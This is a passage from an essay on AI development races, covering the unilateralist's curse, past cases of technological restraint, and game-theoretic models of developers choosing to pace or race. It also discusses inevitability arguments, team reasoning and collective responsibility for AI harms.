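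Through *imitation*, a leading company that holds back may give others the confidence to do the same, while one that goes ahead may lead several others to follow. Once one does go ahead, humanity can no longer be said to have refrained, but the number of companies that follow still matters because ten projects are harder to shut down than one.

### The unilateralist's curse

A developer might go ahead when others hold back because it is greedy or reckless, but an honest mistake is enough. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two, reportedly thinking they could do little harm and would provide some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

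Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this as an example of what they call the unilateralist's curse. When several agents can each do something that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgement of whether it would be good, somebody is too likely to do it. This can happen even if all of them are unbiased and care only about the common good, because the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable opinion. Similarly, Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

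In the model that Bostrom and his colleagues use, a project has a true value, which is negative if the project would do more harm than good. Each agent's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and each goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If *p* is the probability that one agent wrongly thinks a harmful project is good, the probability that at least one of *N* agents does so is:

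*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

This is the same calculation as for the ten developers. If *p* is 0.05 and *N* is 10, then *P* is about 0.40, which leaves a 0.60 chance that all ten hold back. But in this model, *p* comes from the agents' errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and the project is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, a single agent has a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% for four agents, 82% for ten, and 97% for twenty.

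As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents become less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is to demand stronger evidence. If good and bad projects are equally common, and their values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, two agents do best by going ahead only when their estimates are above 0.54 standard deviations. For four agents, the threshold is 1. The agents could also let a majority decide, or let the tallest person decide, since that person is no more likely than anyone else to be too optimistic.

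A vote would raise the question of who should vote. Bostrom and his colleagues point out that some people can't carry out a project because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. A vote among frontier AI developers would leave out everyone who had decided against becoming one. It would also leave out the people the decision affects, who may greatly outnumber the voters.

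The curse can also work in the opposite direction. If an initiative needs everyone's agreement, one agent who underestimates its value can spoil it, as when a permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. A worldwide pause in AI development faces both versions, because a developer that goes ahead with AI also spoils the pause. A beneficial pause might fail because one developer wrongly thought it harmful.

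### When the curse applies

The mathematics depends on agents acting on their own estimates without considering why others are holding back. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that sensible agents would consider this. For example, five developers might each judge correctly three times out of four whether a system would be good or bad, when both are equally likely. If one judges that it would be good and the others follow their own judgements, her decision makes a difference only if all four judge that it would be bad. In that case, the chance that she is right is 1 in 28, so she should hold back.

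But if all five reason this way, they will all hold back regardless of what they think, so their restraint is no longer evidence of what they think. She might as well follow her own judgement again, and so might the others. The post's solution is for agents to choose at random. If there are fifteen of them, and building a harmful system is as bad as missing out on a good one, each agent who likes the idea should go ahead about 15% of the time. Mistakes are then less common than with naive agents, but a majority vote reduces them much further.

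The five developers' reasoning is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. A rival's restraint is evidence of danger only if the rival could have gone ahead, so a company that is merely waiting for chips provides no such evidence. The reasoning also depends on the assumption, which Bostrom and his colleagues make, that it doesn't matter who builds the system. Many AI developers think the world would be safer if they built it before someone more careless did, so they won't ignore the cases in which somebody else goes ahead, which may be the ones that worry them most.

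The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. AI researchers read the same papers, move between the same companies and often know each other. If they make the same mistakes, another developer adds less risk than the formula implies, but a vote among them also corrects fewer mistakes.

Developers also have motives other than the common good. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that if agents have different values or selfish incentives, it no longer follows that somebody will act more often than they should. The commenter is right about the proof, but the main selfish incentives in AI are money and prestige, and both seem more likely to make a developer go ahead than hold back.

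The post objects that people who acted alone have done a great deal of good, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and his colleagues concede that unilateral action may have benefited humanity overall. They reply that past societies may have been so hostile to independent thinking that the curse happened to benefit them. The damage a mistake would have done also matters. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have wasted some time and soap, so his success is a poor guide to whether one company should release a system that it couldn't recall.

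### Four attempts at restraint

Scientists and governments have tried to hold back from other technologies. Scientists make *recombinant DNA* by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The *Montreal Protocol* limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in fridges and spray cans. *Heritable genome editing* changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. *Mirror life* would consist of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in known life.

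| | Who decided | How it bound others | Who broke it | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | American microbiologists | Professional pressure, and later the rules of research funders | Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium | It ended in 1975, and the research is now routine |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Governments | A treaty, national laws and limits on trade | Most seriously, factories in eastern China that made a banned CFC in the 2010s | In force, with nearly all the original chemicals gone |
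| Heritable genome editing | Scientific bodies and individual states | Professional norms, and laws in many countries | He Jiankui, in 2018 | No worldwide ban |
| Mirror life, 2024 | A group of 38 scientists, then some funders | Reputation and funding | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | Not yet possible |

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research comes closest to meeting the standard for refraining. Some biologists feared that bacteria with new genes might escape and spread disease. In mid-1974, as Bostrom and his colleagues describe, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop the experiments until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines. The researchers who stopped knew they could do the experiments and must often have been tempted, since the first to publish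 would get the credit. Few laboratories had the technique, and those outside the United States held back too.

One could therefore say that humanity refrained, but only for about eight months and only from certain experiments. The scientists wanted to use the technology safely, not give it up, and they could expect to resume soon without a rival getting ahead. The guidelines that followed were harder to keep. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were trying to copy the insulin gene used bacterial DNA that the US National Institutes of Health hadn't yet approved for the purpose.

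The Montreal Protocol, agreed to by governments rather than scientists, is much more than a set of separate decisions to hold back. Its members agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals at home and not to trade in them with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Richer members pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to other chemicals. If the members can't reach a consensus on tightening an existing limit, a two-thirds majority can tighten it for all of them, including those who voted against it.

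Still, not everyone who could make CFCs stopped. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery. If refraining requires every capable producer to hold back, humanity failed to refrain. But the ozone layer is still recovering, because a few thousand tonnes of CFCs do far less damage than a million. A limit on AI that 99% of developers obeyed might achieve much less if the remaining developer could build the system everyone was worried about.

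It is also unclear how much refraining the treaty still involves. Someone who buys a fridge without CFCs isn't refraining from buying one with CFCs, because ordinary shops don't sell those. Most manufacturers have switched to other chemicals and have little reason to go back. The governments refrained when they gave up CFCs, which were useful, and they then made sure that hardly anyone else would have to refrain.

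Heritable genome editing shows that a few people can end humanity's restraint. In 2015 scientists at an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the technique was safe and there was broad agreement in society. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Only a few colleagues had helped him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and state media confirmed that his experiment had led to the birth of a third child.

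The case fits the unilateralist's curse well. Many laboratories could edit embryos, and nearly all of them thought it was too early to start a pregnancy, but someone who disagreed went ahead. The curse describes people acting for the common good, though, and he may also have wanted to be first. Other scientists called for a worldwide moratorium in 2019, and China made such experiments a crime, but no treaty followed. By the end of 2025, several American companies were raising money to study the technique. Humanity can no longer refrain from starting such a pregnancy, because one scientist already has, even though other laboratories still hold back.

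Mirror life may at first seem the clearest example of humanity turning a technology down. The natural enemies of bacteria, including immune systems, might not recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and crops. In December 2024, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), 38 scientists from nine countries urged that nobody create such organisms without compelling evidence that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post about the warning, summarises it as recommending that "humanity avoid creating mirror bacteria".

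But nobody is able to create them yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that it might become possible in ten to thirty years. Like the man at the wide river, scientists can't yet refrain from creating mirror life, only from trying to. Some of them clearly have refrained from trying. JCVI, an American genomics institute, notes that several of the scientists who wrote the warning once had mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) says that no research group is known to be working on them now, although the EU, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Several American funders have said they won't support this work, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

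So particular scientists and funders held back early, when few people had much to lose. Their restraint may not last once mirror life becomes easier to make. *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that falling costs could widen the range of people who might attempt it. That would be like going from ten developers to twenty, or to two hundred. Some of the scientists behind the original warning argue in Think Global Health that self-restraint won't be enough and that governments need to adopt lasting policies.

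### Where AI differs

AI is easier to restrain than genome editing in one way, because far fewer organisations can build a frontier system. A laboratory with modest equipment can edit an embryo, but a frontier system needs a huge number of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. In this respect AI is more like CFCs, which came mainly from a small number of chemical companies.

In other respects, AI is a harder case than any of the four. The biologists who gave up mirror bacteria lost a scientific ambition, and WHO notes that chemists may be able to supply the useful mirror molecules without the bacteria. Companies that gave up CFCs could sell substitutes. AI developers already earn large sums from their systems and expect to earn more from better ones, and it isn't clear what they could sell instead. They would also have to stop work already under way that their staff and investors joined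 them to pursue.

AI developers may also find it hard to tell whether they are refraining. A factory is either making CFC-11 or it isn't, and He Jiankui could hardly have been unsure whether the twins had been born. But a developer that makes its systems a little more capable each time can sincerely say at every step that it hasn't built superintelligence and doesn't yet intend to, and could still end up building it.

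People who worry about mirror life have a similar problem, since many of the steps towards it are useful in themselves. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a discussion in which Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, argued for clear, narrow red lines. Some scientists would draw one at the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the part of a cell that makes proteins, because a researcher can know whether she is building one. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a limit on the computing power used to train a system. A developer that stopped at the limit could truthfully say it was refraining from something, and inspectors could check that claim.

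## How competition can produce a result that nobody wants

A developer that wants to stop at such a limit may still train past it because it expects its rivals to do so. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly. According to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, 2026), Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk replied "Dario is right". Pacing means deliberately slowing down without stopping. The race went on, although much of the public also wants a slower pace. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

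Nearly everyone can sincerely want AI development to go slower even while it goes fast. Something similar happens in a crowded restaurant, where people raise their voices so that their friends can hear them. This makes the room louder, so the next table has to speak up as well. Eventually everyone is shouting, though everyone would prefer a quiet conversation. Their behaviour shows only what each of them prefers to do when everyone else is shouting, not that they enjoy it.

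### Two games between developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pace or race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the developer choosing, counting everything it cares about, including its own safety.

| What the developer does | If the other paces | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Paces | 4 | 0 |
| Races, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Races, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |

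The prisoner's dilemma is a thought experiment that came out of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). If two developers can each either race or pace, racing is better for each of them whatever the other does. A developer that races gets 5 instead of 4 if the other paces, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 2 each, though they could have had 4 each if both had paced. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that was certain its rival would pace would still do better by racing.

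In the stag hunt, a developer's best choice depends on what the other developer does. If *p* is the chance that the other paces, then pacing yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to pace should race, even though it would prefer that both pace and thinks its rival probably will.

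A slowdown in the prisoner's dilemma needs coercion, or something else that changes the payoffs. If a government imposes a penalty worth more than 2 on any developer that races, pacing becomes better whatever the other developer does. A penalty of 1.5 is too small for that, but it turns the game into a stag hunt, in which pacing is better if the other developer is more than 50% likely to pace. If the developers play the game repeatedly, each can also threaten to race forever once the other has raced. With these payoffs, the threat works as long as there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round.

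In the stag hunt, each developer will pace without being forced if it has good evidence that the other will too. A promise is poor evidence because even a developer that intends to race has a reason to make one. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the promise persuades its rival to pace. This is why Altman's and Musk's replies to Amodei, even if sincere, couldn't establish that their companies would pace.

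Both games can end with two developers racing when each would rather that both paced. But some developers may prefer racing together to pacing together, so the race alone doesn't show whether they wanted that result. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who develop unsafely get 2 each per round and two who develop safely get 1 each, but unsafe play adds a risk of disaster that builds up over the race. Each of two safe players can expect a total of 59, whereas each of two unsafe players can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. The unsafe pair is better off if the chance of disaster is below about 13%. To know whether developers are getting a result they don't want, we have to know how dangerous they think the race is, which we can't infer from the fact that they are racing.

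### One stag hunt inside another

Landemore, a political scientist, and Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that the AI race is a stag hunt in two ways. The name comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but the stag then escapes. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only when he stops trusting the others to stay.

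One stag hunt is among AI laboratories, and the other is between the American and Chinese governments. In both, the stag is AI that advances slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Landemore and Tang think the race between governments helps keep the race between laboratories going, because American laboratories and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if they slowed down.

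Succeeding in both hunts is harder than succeeding in either alone. Suppose an American laboratory will gain from pacing only if its American rivals and China all pace. It estimates a 90% chance that its American rivals will pace and a 70% chance that China will, and it treats the two as independent. Each chance is above the two-thirds threshold set by the payoffs in the table, but the chance that everyone paces is only 63%, so the laboratory should race.

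The same problem arises with more developers. If a single racer is enough to make cooperation fail, each developer needs to be at least two thirds sure that all the others will hold back for holding back to make sense. With ten others, as in the earlier example, that chance is only about 60% even if each of them is 95% likely to hold back, so every developer could trust each of the others and still have reason to race.

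Landemore and Tang conclude that competitors need to be able to see whether the others are cooperating. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators examine their systems with access like an employee's. But a rival government has little reason to believe evaluators who are hired by the laboratories and use the laboratories' own definitions of danger. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an independent citizens' assembly as a witness that all sides can believe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development, and they also make verification a key part of it because the parties don't trust each other.

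Whether the laboratories' race is a stag hunt matters less than Landemore and Tang suggest, because a government could penalise racing between laboratories in its own country even if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. No authority could do the same to the United States and China, so the question of whether assurance would be enough applies mainly to them.

### If the winner takes everything

In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, quotes a similar view before disputing it: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." On this view, the winner gains a permanent advantage over everyone else, and threats to retaliate in the next round are useless because there won't be a next round.

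The possibility of a decisive win changes the stag hunt in two ways. It makes racing alone more attractive, and once racing alone is worth more than 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. It also makes pacing alone worse, since the developer or country that held back loses for good. The second change by itself leaves the game a stag hunt but makes trust much riskier. If pacing alone were worth −6 instead of 0, each side would have to be about 89% sure that the other would pace before choosing to pace itself.

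In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race. A country that expects a rival to gain this advantage may go to war to prevent it. The winner may also lose control of its system, or stop being a democracy if it was one. They conclude that countries face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

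Their conclusion depends on how bad those dangers are compared with losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a group that includes Aguirre, make this comparison explicit. In their model two states each choose to pause or to race. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a racing winner has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. If the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0, winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. For two evenly matched states that can judge their chances fairly well, their formulas give these results:

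- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other does. This is a stag hunt.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

So the race can be a stag hunt even if the winner takes everything, as long as catastrophe is much worse than defeat. Someone who thinks living under a rival's AI would be about as bad as extinction will put *C* near 0 and want to race. Beliefs about the size of the risk also matter. If a state thinks racing carries a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%, the lower threshold rises from 1.6 to about 2.9, even though the model also assumes that a more careful racer gains less speed.

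Neither of the two simple games covers a race with a clear leader. Roussel and colleagues find that a state that is well ahead may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind races because the pause is its best chance to catch up. If the United States is ahead and China is behind, proof that America has slowed down could encourage China to speed up. China would need some other reason to slow down, such as a share of the benefits or a threat.

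Landemore and Tang are therefore describing a race between governments that fear catastrophe much more than defeat. Trump's remark suggests that he sees the race differently, and one such government is enough to prevent cooperation. Even if China's own preferences fit a stag hunt, it should race if it believes that the United States will race whatever happens. The participants may also be playing more than one game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing how AI models behave, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Two companies might agree to a safety test if each were assured that the other would run it too, but train smaller models only if there were a penalty for refusing.

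### From one-shot races to paced ones

Economists and philosophers were modelling AI races well before laboratories like today's existed. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

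A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *μ*, which is high if skill matters much more than cutting corners. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each balances a better chance of winning against a greater risk of disaster. When *μ* is less than *en*, where *n* is the number of teams, they all choose the same safety level, *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

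With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose one fifth, which raises the chance to 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions and there is no risk, but five teams still face a 60% chance of disaster. No team wants a disaster, and at full enmity all would be better off agreeing to take full precautions, since each would then have the same chance of winning and the winner's AI would be safe.

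The model's main surprise is that information can be harmful. If the two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that secrecy about progress may sometimes be better, though they note that it makes trust harder to build.

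In later models, the participants choose more than how carelessly to race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include the returns states earn during the race and their beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate for everyone and finds that these could make cooperation possible.

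*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the more capable company's AI gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, the companies won't simply keep racing, and they can both slow down without a government forcing them to. In between, either outcome can last, as in a stag hunt, and a company gains nothing by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. This small difference is enough to keep both companies racing even when they would prefer that both slow down.

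When the risk is low, however, both companies make more money by racing together than by pacing together. They are then getting what they want, so it can be false that nobody wants the race, even if most of the public is against it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company counts only its own lost profits and so ignores most of the harm that a disaster would do. Companies that cared about this harm would find it easier to pace.

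In this model, information also makes a slowdown easier to sustain, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model. If a company can hide a new system until release, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating on a slowdown more tempting. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only make them more anxious. When companies can respond to each other over time, the threat of a renewed race can deter both from cheating, but only if each can see what the other is doing.

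### Is advanced AI inevitable?

People who call advanced AI inevitable often think that competition removes anyone who refuses to compete, so what the participants want makes no difference in the long run. This is a form of technological determinism, the idea that technology develops and changes society largely regardless of what people choose.

Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, has proposed a mechanism for this. People and organisations can often choose which technologies to use and how, but they face economic and military competition. Over long periods, the choices that make a society richer or stronger tend to spread, while societies that choose otherwise copy them, lose power or disappear. On this account, someone who studies the whole world over centuries will find much less choice than someone who looks closely at one company or one decade.

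Japan's rulers, for example, restricted contact with foreigners for more than two hundred years. In 1853 Americans arrived in warships to demand that the country open its ports, and within a few decades Japan had railways, factories and a modern army. Japanese leaders chose those things, but they did so knowing what had happened to countries that couldn't defend themselves.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen beforehand. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. The scientist Jared Diamond called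 farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

The farming example is more troubling than the stag hunt because assurance that others would cooperate might not have helped. Even if every hunter-gatherer band in a region had agreed not to farm, one group of farmers from elsewhere could have pushed them all out. Assadi admits in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* that no early farmer left a record explaining the decision, so the account is only plausible. Farming resembles the path through the forest in that it spread through what many people did, without any of them aiming at a world of farms. But the villagers could have taken the road instead, and people with farmers for neighbours had no such easy alternative.

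Assadi thinks that three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid harmful ways of competing. States could coordinate strongly without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its rivals, as people on remote islands did before anyone had the ships to reach them. If competition is certain to decide the future when all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose there is an 80% chance of no world government, a 50% chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 70% chance that defence won't be strong enough if both are missing. Leaving aside extinction and AI takeover, the chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 28%.

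Assadi argues that we can't be sure humanity will choose its future, not that it won't. The argument also concerns very long periods. Even if competition will produce advanced AI sometime in the next thousand years, a treaty could still delay it by twenty years, and most people who call for a pause would welcome that.

Saying that a race is inevitable can also help to make it happen. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The belief that nobody can stop the race changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would race anyway, but it can decide the outcome of a stag hunt. If each developer's confidence that the other will hold back falls from 70% to 60%, both start racing, and the prediction that the race was unstoppable will seem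 to have been correct.

### Rules change what competition rewards

The pressure of competition varies, and people can change what competition rewards. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that the structure of the international system affects how strongly states compete. Leaders do more to speed up the adoption of new technology when they fear attack or coercion by other countries. If so, the pressure to build AI depends partly on the alliances, treaties and threats that people make.

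Some societies also give up competitive advantages without collapsing. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and they might be richer if they used more of it. He suspects that they can do this only because people now live well above subsistence and technology changes too fast for competition to weed out inefficient habits. That may be true over thousands of years, but it gives a government no reason to believe that it must allow a particular kind of AI this year.

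Assadi's best example of people changing the rules themselves comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots far enough apart that their nets wouldn't interfere. Each fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced these rules themselves. They still competed to sell fish, but they no longer gained by racing each other to the best water.

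Countries could try something similar by each depositing a large sum that they would lose if they broke an agreement, as Jon Hovi and his colleagues have proposed for environmental treaties. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a deposit worth more than 2 would make pacing the better choice for both developers. This would be coercion, but they would have arranged it themselves, without any government above them.

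Someone would still have to detect violations of the agreement. Assadi mentions a 2015 programming contest that asked for harmless-looking software to check whether objects were nuclear warheads. The winning program could secretly make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for destroying weapons it had kept. Rival states would face the same danger if they had to trust shared software to count AI chips. People can change the rules of competition, so the race isn't fated, but that doesn't mean the United States and China could easily agree on new rules.

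### Asking what "we" should do

So far each developer has asked, "What should I do, given what the others will probably do?" The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden noticed that people often ask instead, "What should we do?" Suppose two friends who have lost each other at a festival can each wait in a dry tent or a leaking one. Each should go to whichever tent the other will choose, even if that is the leaking one. Ordinary game theory gives neither friend a reason to expect the other in the dry tent rather than the leaking one, yet nearly everyone would go to the dry tent.

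Bacharach and Sugden explain this by *team reasoning*. Each friend asks, "What should we do?", sees that the best plan is for both to go to the dry tent, and does her part. Two developers who reasoned this way would both pace in the stag hunt, because mutual pacing is the best outcome for the pair. They would also pace in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that asked only "What should I do?" would not pace, however much it trusted the other.

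Team reasoners needn't assume that everybody thinks as they do. Bacharach allowed for the possibility that others won't. Suppose that each developer reasons as a team with probability *w* and races otherwise, and that a team reasoner wants the best average result for the two of them. In the stag hunt, if team reasoners pace, that average is

4*w*² + 3*w*(1 − *w*) + 2(1 − *w*)²

If they race, it is 2. Pacing is better when *w* is above one third, so team reasoning halves the confidence the developers need. In the prisoner's dilemma, team reasoners should pace however small *w* is, because the pair gets 5 in total when only one races and 4 when both do. But the one that paces then gets 0, and its shareholders may object to its reasoning on behalf of a competitor. In Sugden's more cautious version, a person has reason to do her part only if she has reason to believe that the others are reasoning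 the same way, so assurance is needed again.

On Bacharach's account, team reasoning doesn't by itself make humanity a "we", because a person has to see herself as a member of a group before she asks "What should we do?" He thought that people tend to see themselves this way when they can get something they all want only by acting together. But the "we" may exist only in her mind. An executive could ask what the AI industry should do, decide that it should pace itself, and then discover that none of her rivals had ever thought of the industry as "we".

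If her rivals did ask the same question, and they all knew it, each could come to intend to pace as part of a plan for all of them, and to count on the others to do the same. The developers would then come close to sharing an intention in Bratman's sense, even without a common organisation.

Their decision would depend on whom they included. Two companies that ask what is best for the two of them might decide to raise their prices. At the low risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing together leaves them better off than pacing together, they would decide to race. To reach a plan that is good for people in general, they would have to include people outside the industry, most of whom would not know that anyone was reasoning on their behalf. The developers could pace for humanity's sake in this way, but the plan would still be the developers' and not humanity's.

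## Responsibility when many contribute and none intends the harm

Suppose the race to build advanced AI ends with one of several very capable systems cutting off a large country's electricity for a month, and thousands of people die. No company wanted this, and each says it moved so fast only because of the others. When the families of the dead ask who is responsible, they could mean at least four different things.

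### A ball through a greenhouse

A four-year-old kicks a ball through a neighbour's greenhouse. She caused the damage, but her teenage brother is to blame, because he told her to aim for the glass. Their parents owe the neighbour a new pane, even though they were at work. Whoever looks after the girl tomorrow has a duty to keep the ball away from the greenhouse.

Philosophers who write about collective responsibility usually ask who caused a harm and who is to blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005). Some are more interested in "forward looking" responsibility, or who should repair the harm and prevent it from happening again. The people best placed to do that may have had no part in the harm. After the power cut, the company that built the system may be to blame, an insurer may owe compensation, and a government that had never heard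 of the system may have a duty to stop anyone from building another.

### Two responsibility gaps

A *collective responsibility gap* exists when many agents together cause a harm, but the blame each deserves seems too small for the harm, or they seem to deserve none. Suppose forty people at different companies each skip a small safety check, and a power cut kills thousands of people only because all forty did so. Each deserves a reprimand, but forty reprimands seem too little for thousands of deaths.

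A *machine responsibility gap* exists when a learning system causes a harm that its makers and users could not foresee or control. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that nobody can predict, even in principle, how such machines will behave, so it would be wrong to hold their makers or operators responsible. He thought society must either live with this gap or give up such machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

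Either gap can occur without the other. An inventor working alone might build a robot that learns to do something terrible, and three factories might poison a river with a well-understood chemical. The gaps can also occur together, especially now that AI does a growing share of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

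Suppose one company's model invents a faster way to train AI, a second company's model adapts it, and a third company's model uses it on a huge scale. The resulting system behaves dangerously in a way nobody at the companies foresaw. Each company can then say that it supplied only part of the cause and that it couldn't have predicted the result. Better tools for understanding models might make such results predictable, but each company could still say it supplied only part of the cause. If one company had done all the work, its only excuse would be that it couldn't have predicted the result.

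The machine gap is narrower than Matthias suggests. Someone who lets a tiger out of its cage can predict that it may bite someone, even if he can't predict whom. Similarly, a company that knows its system is unpredictable can be to blame for releasing it, even if the particular harm comes as a surprise. If its staff don't understand what their models are researching because they stopped checking, they are partly to blame for their ignorance. A gap remains only where people took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect a danger of that kind.

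### Three companies and one disaster

In a hypothetical case, a disaster will follow if at least two of three AI companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, train a certain kind of system. Perhaps two such systems would fight over the same computers, while one alone would do little harm. All three companies train one, and the disaster happens. None of them intended it, though each knew of the danger. If any one company had withdrawn, the other two would still have brought about the disaster.

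Under the *difference-making* test, a company causes a harm only if the harm wouldn't have happened without it. By this test, no company caused the disaster. But if only Alder and Birch had gone ahead, both would have caused it, since either could have prevented it by withdrawing. If blame depended on this test, any two companies could escape it by persuading a third to join them. So either the test is wrong or blame doesn't depend on it.

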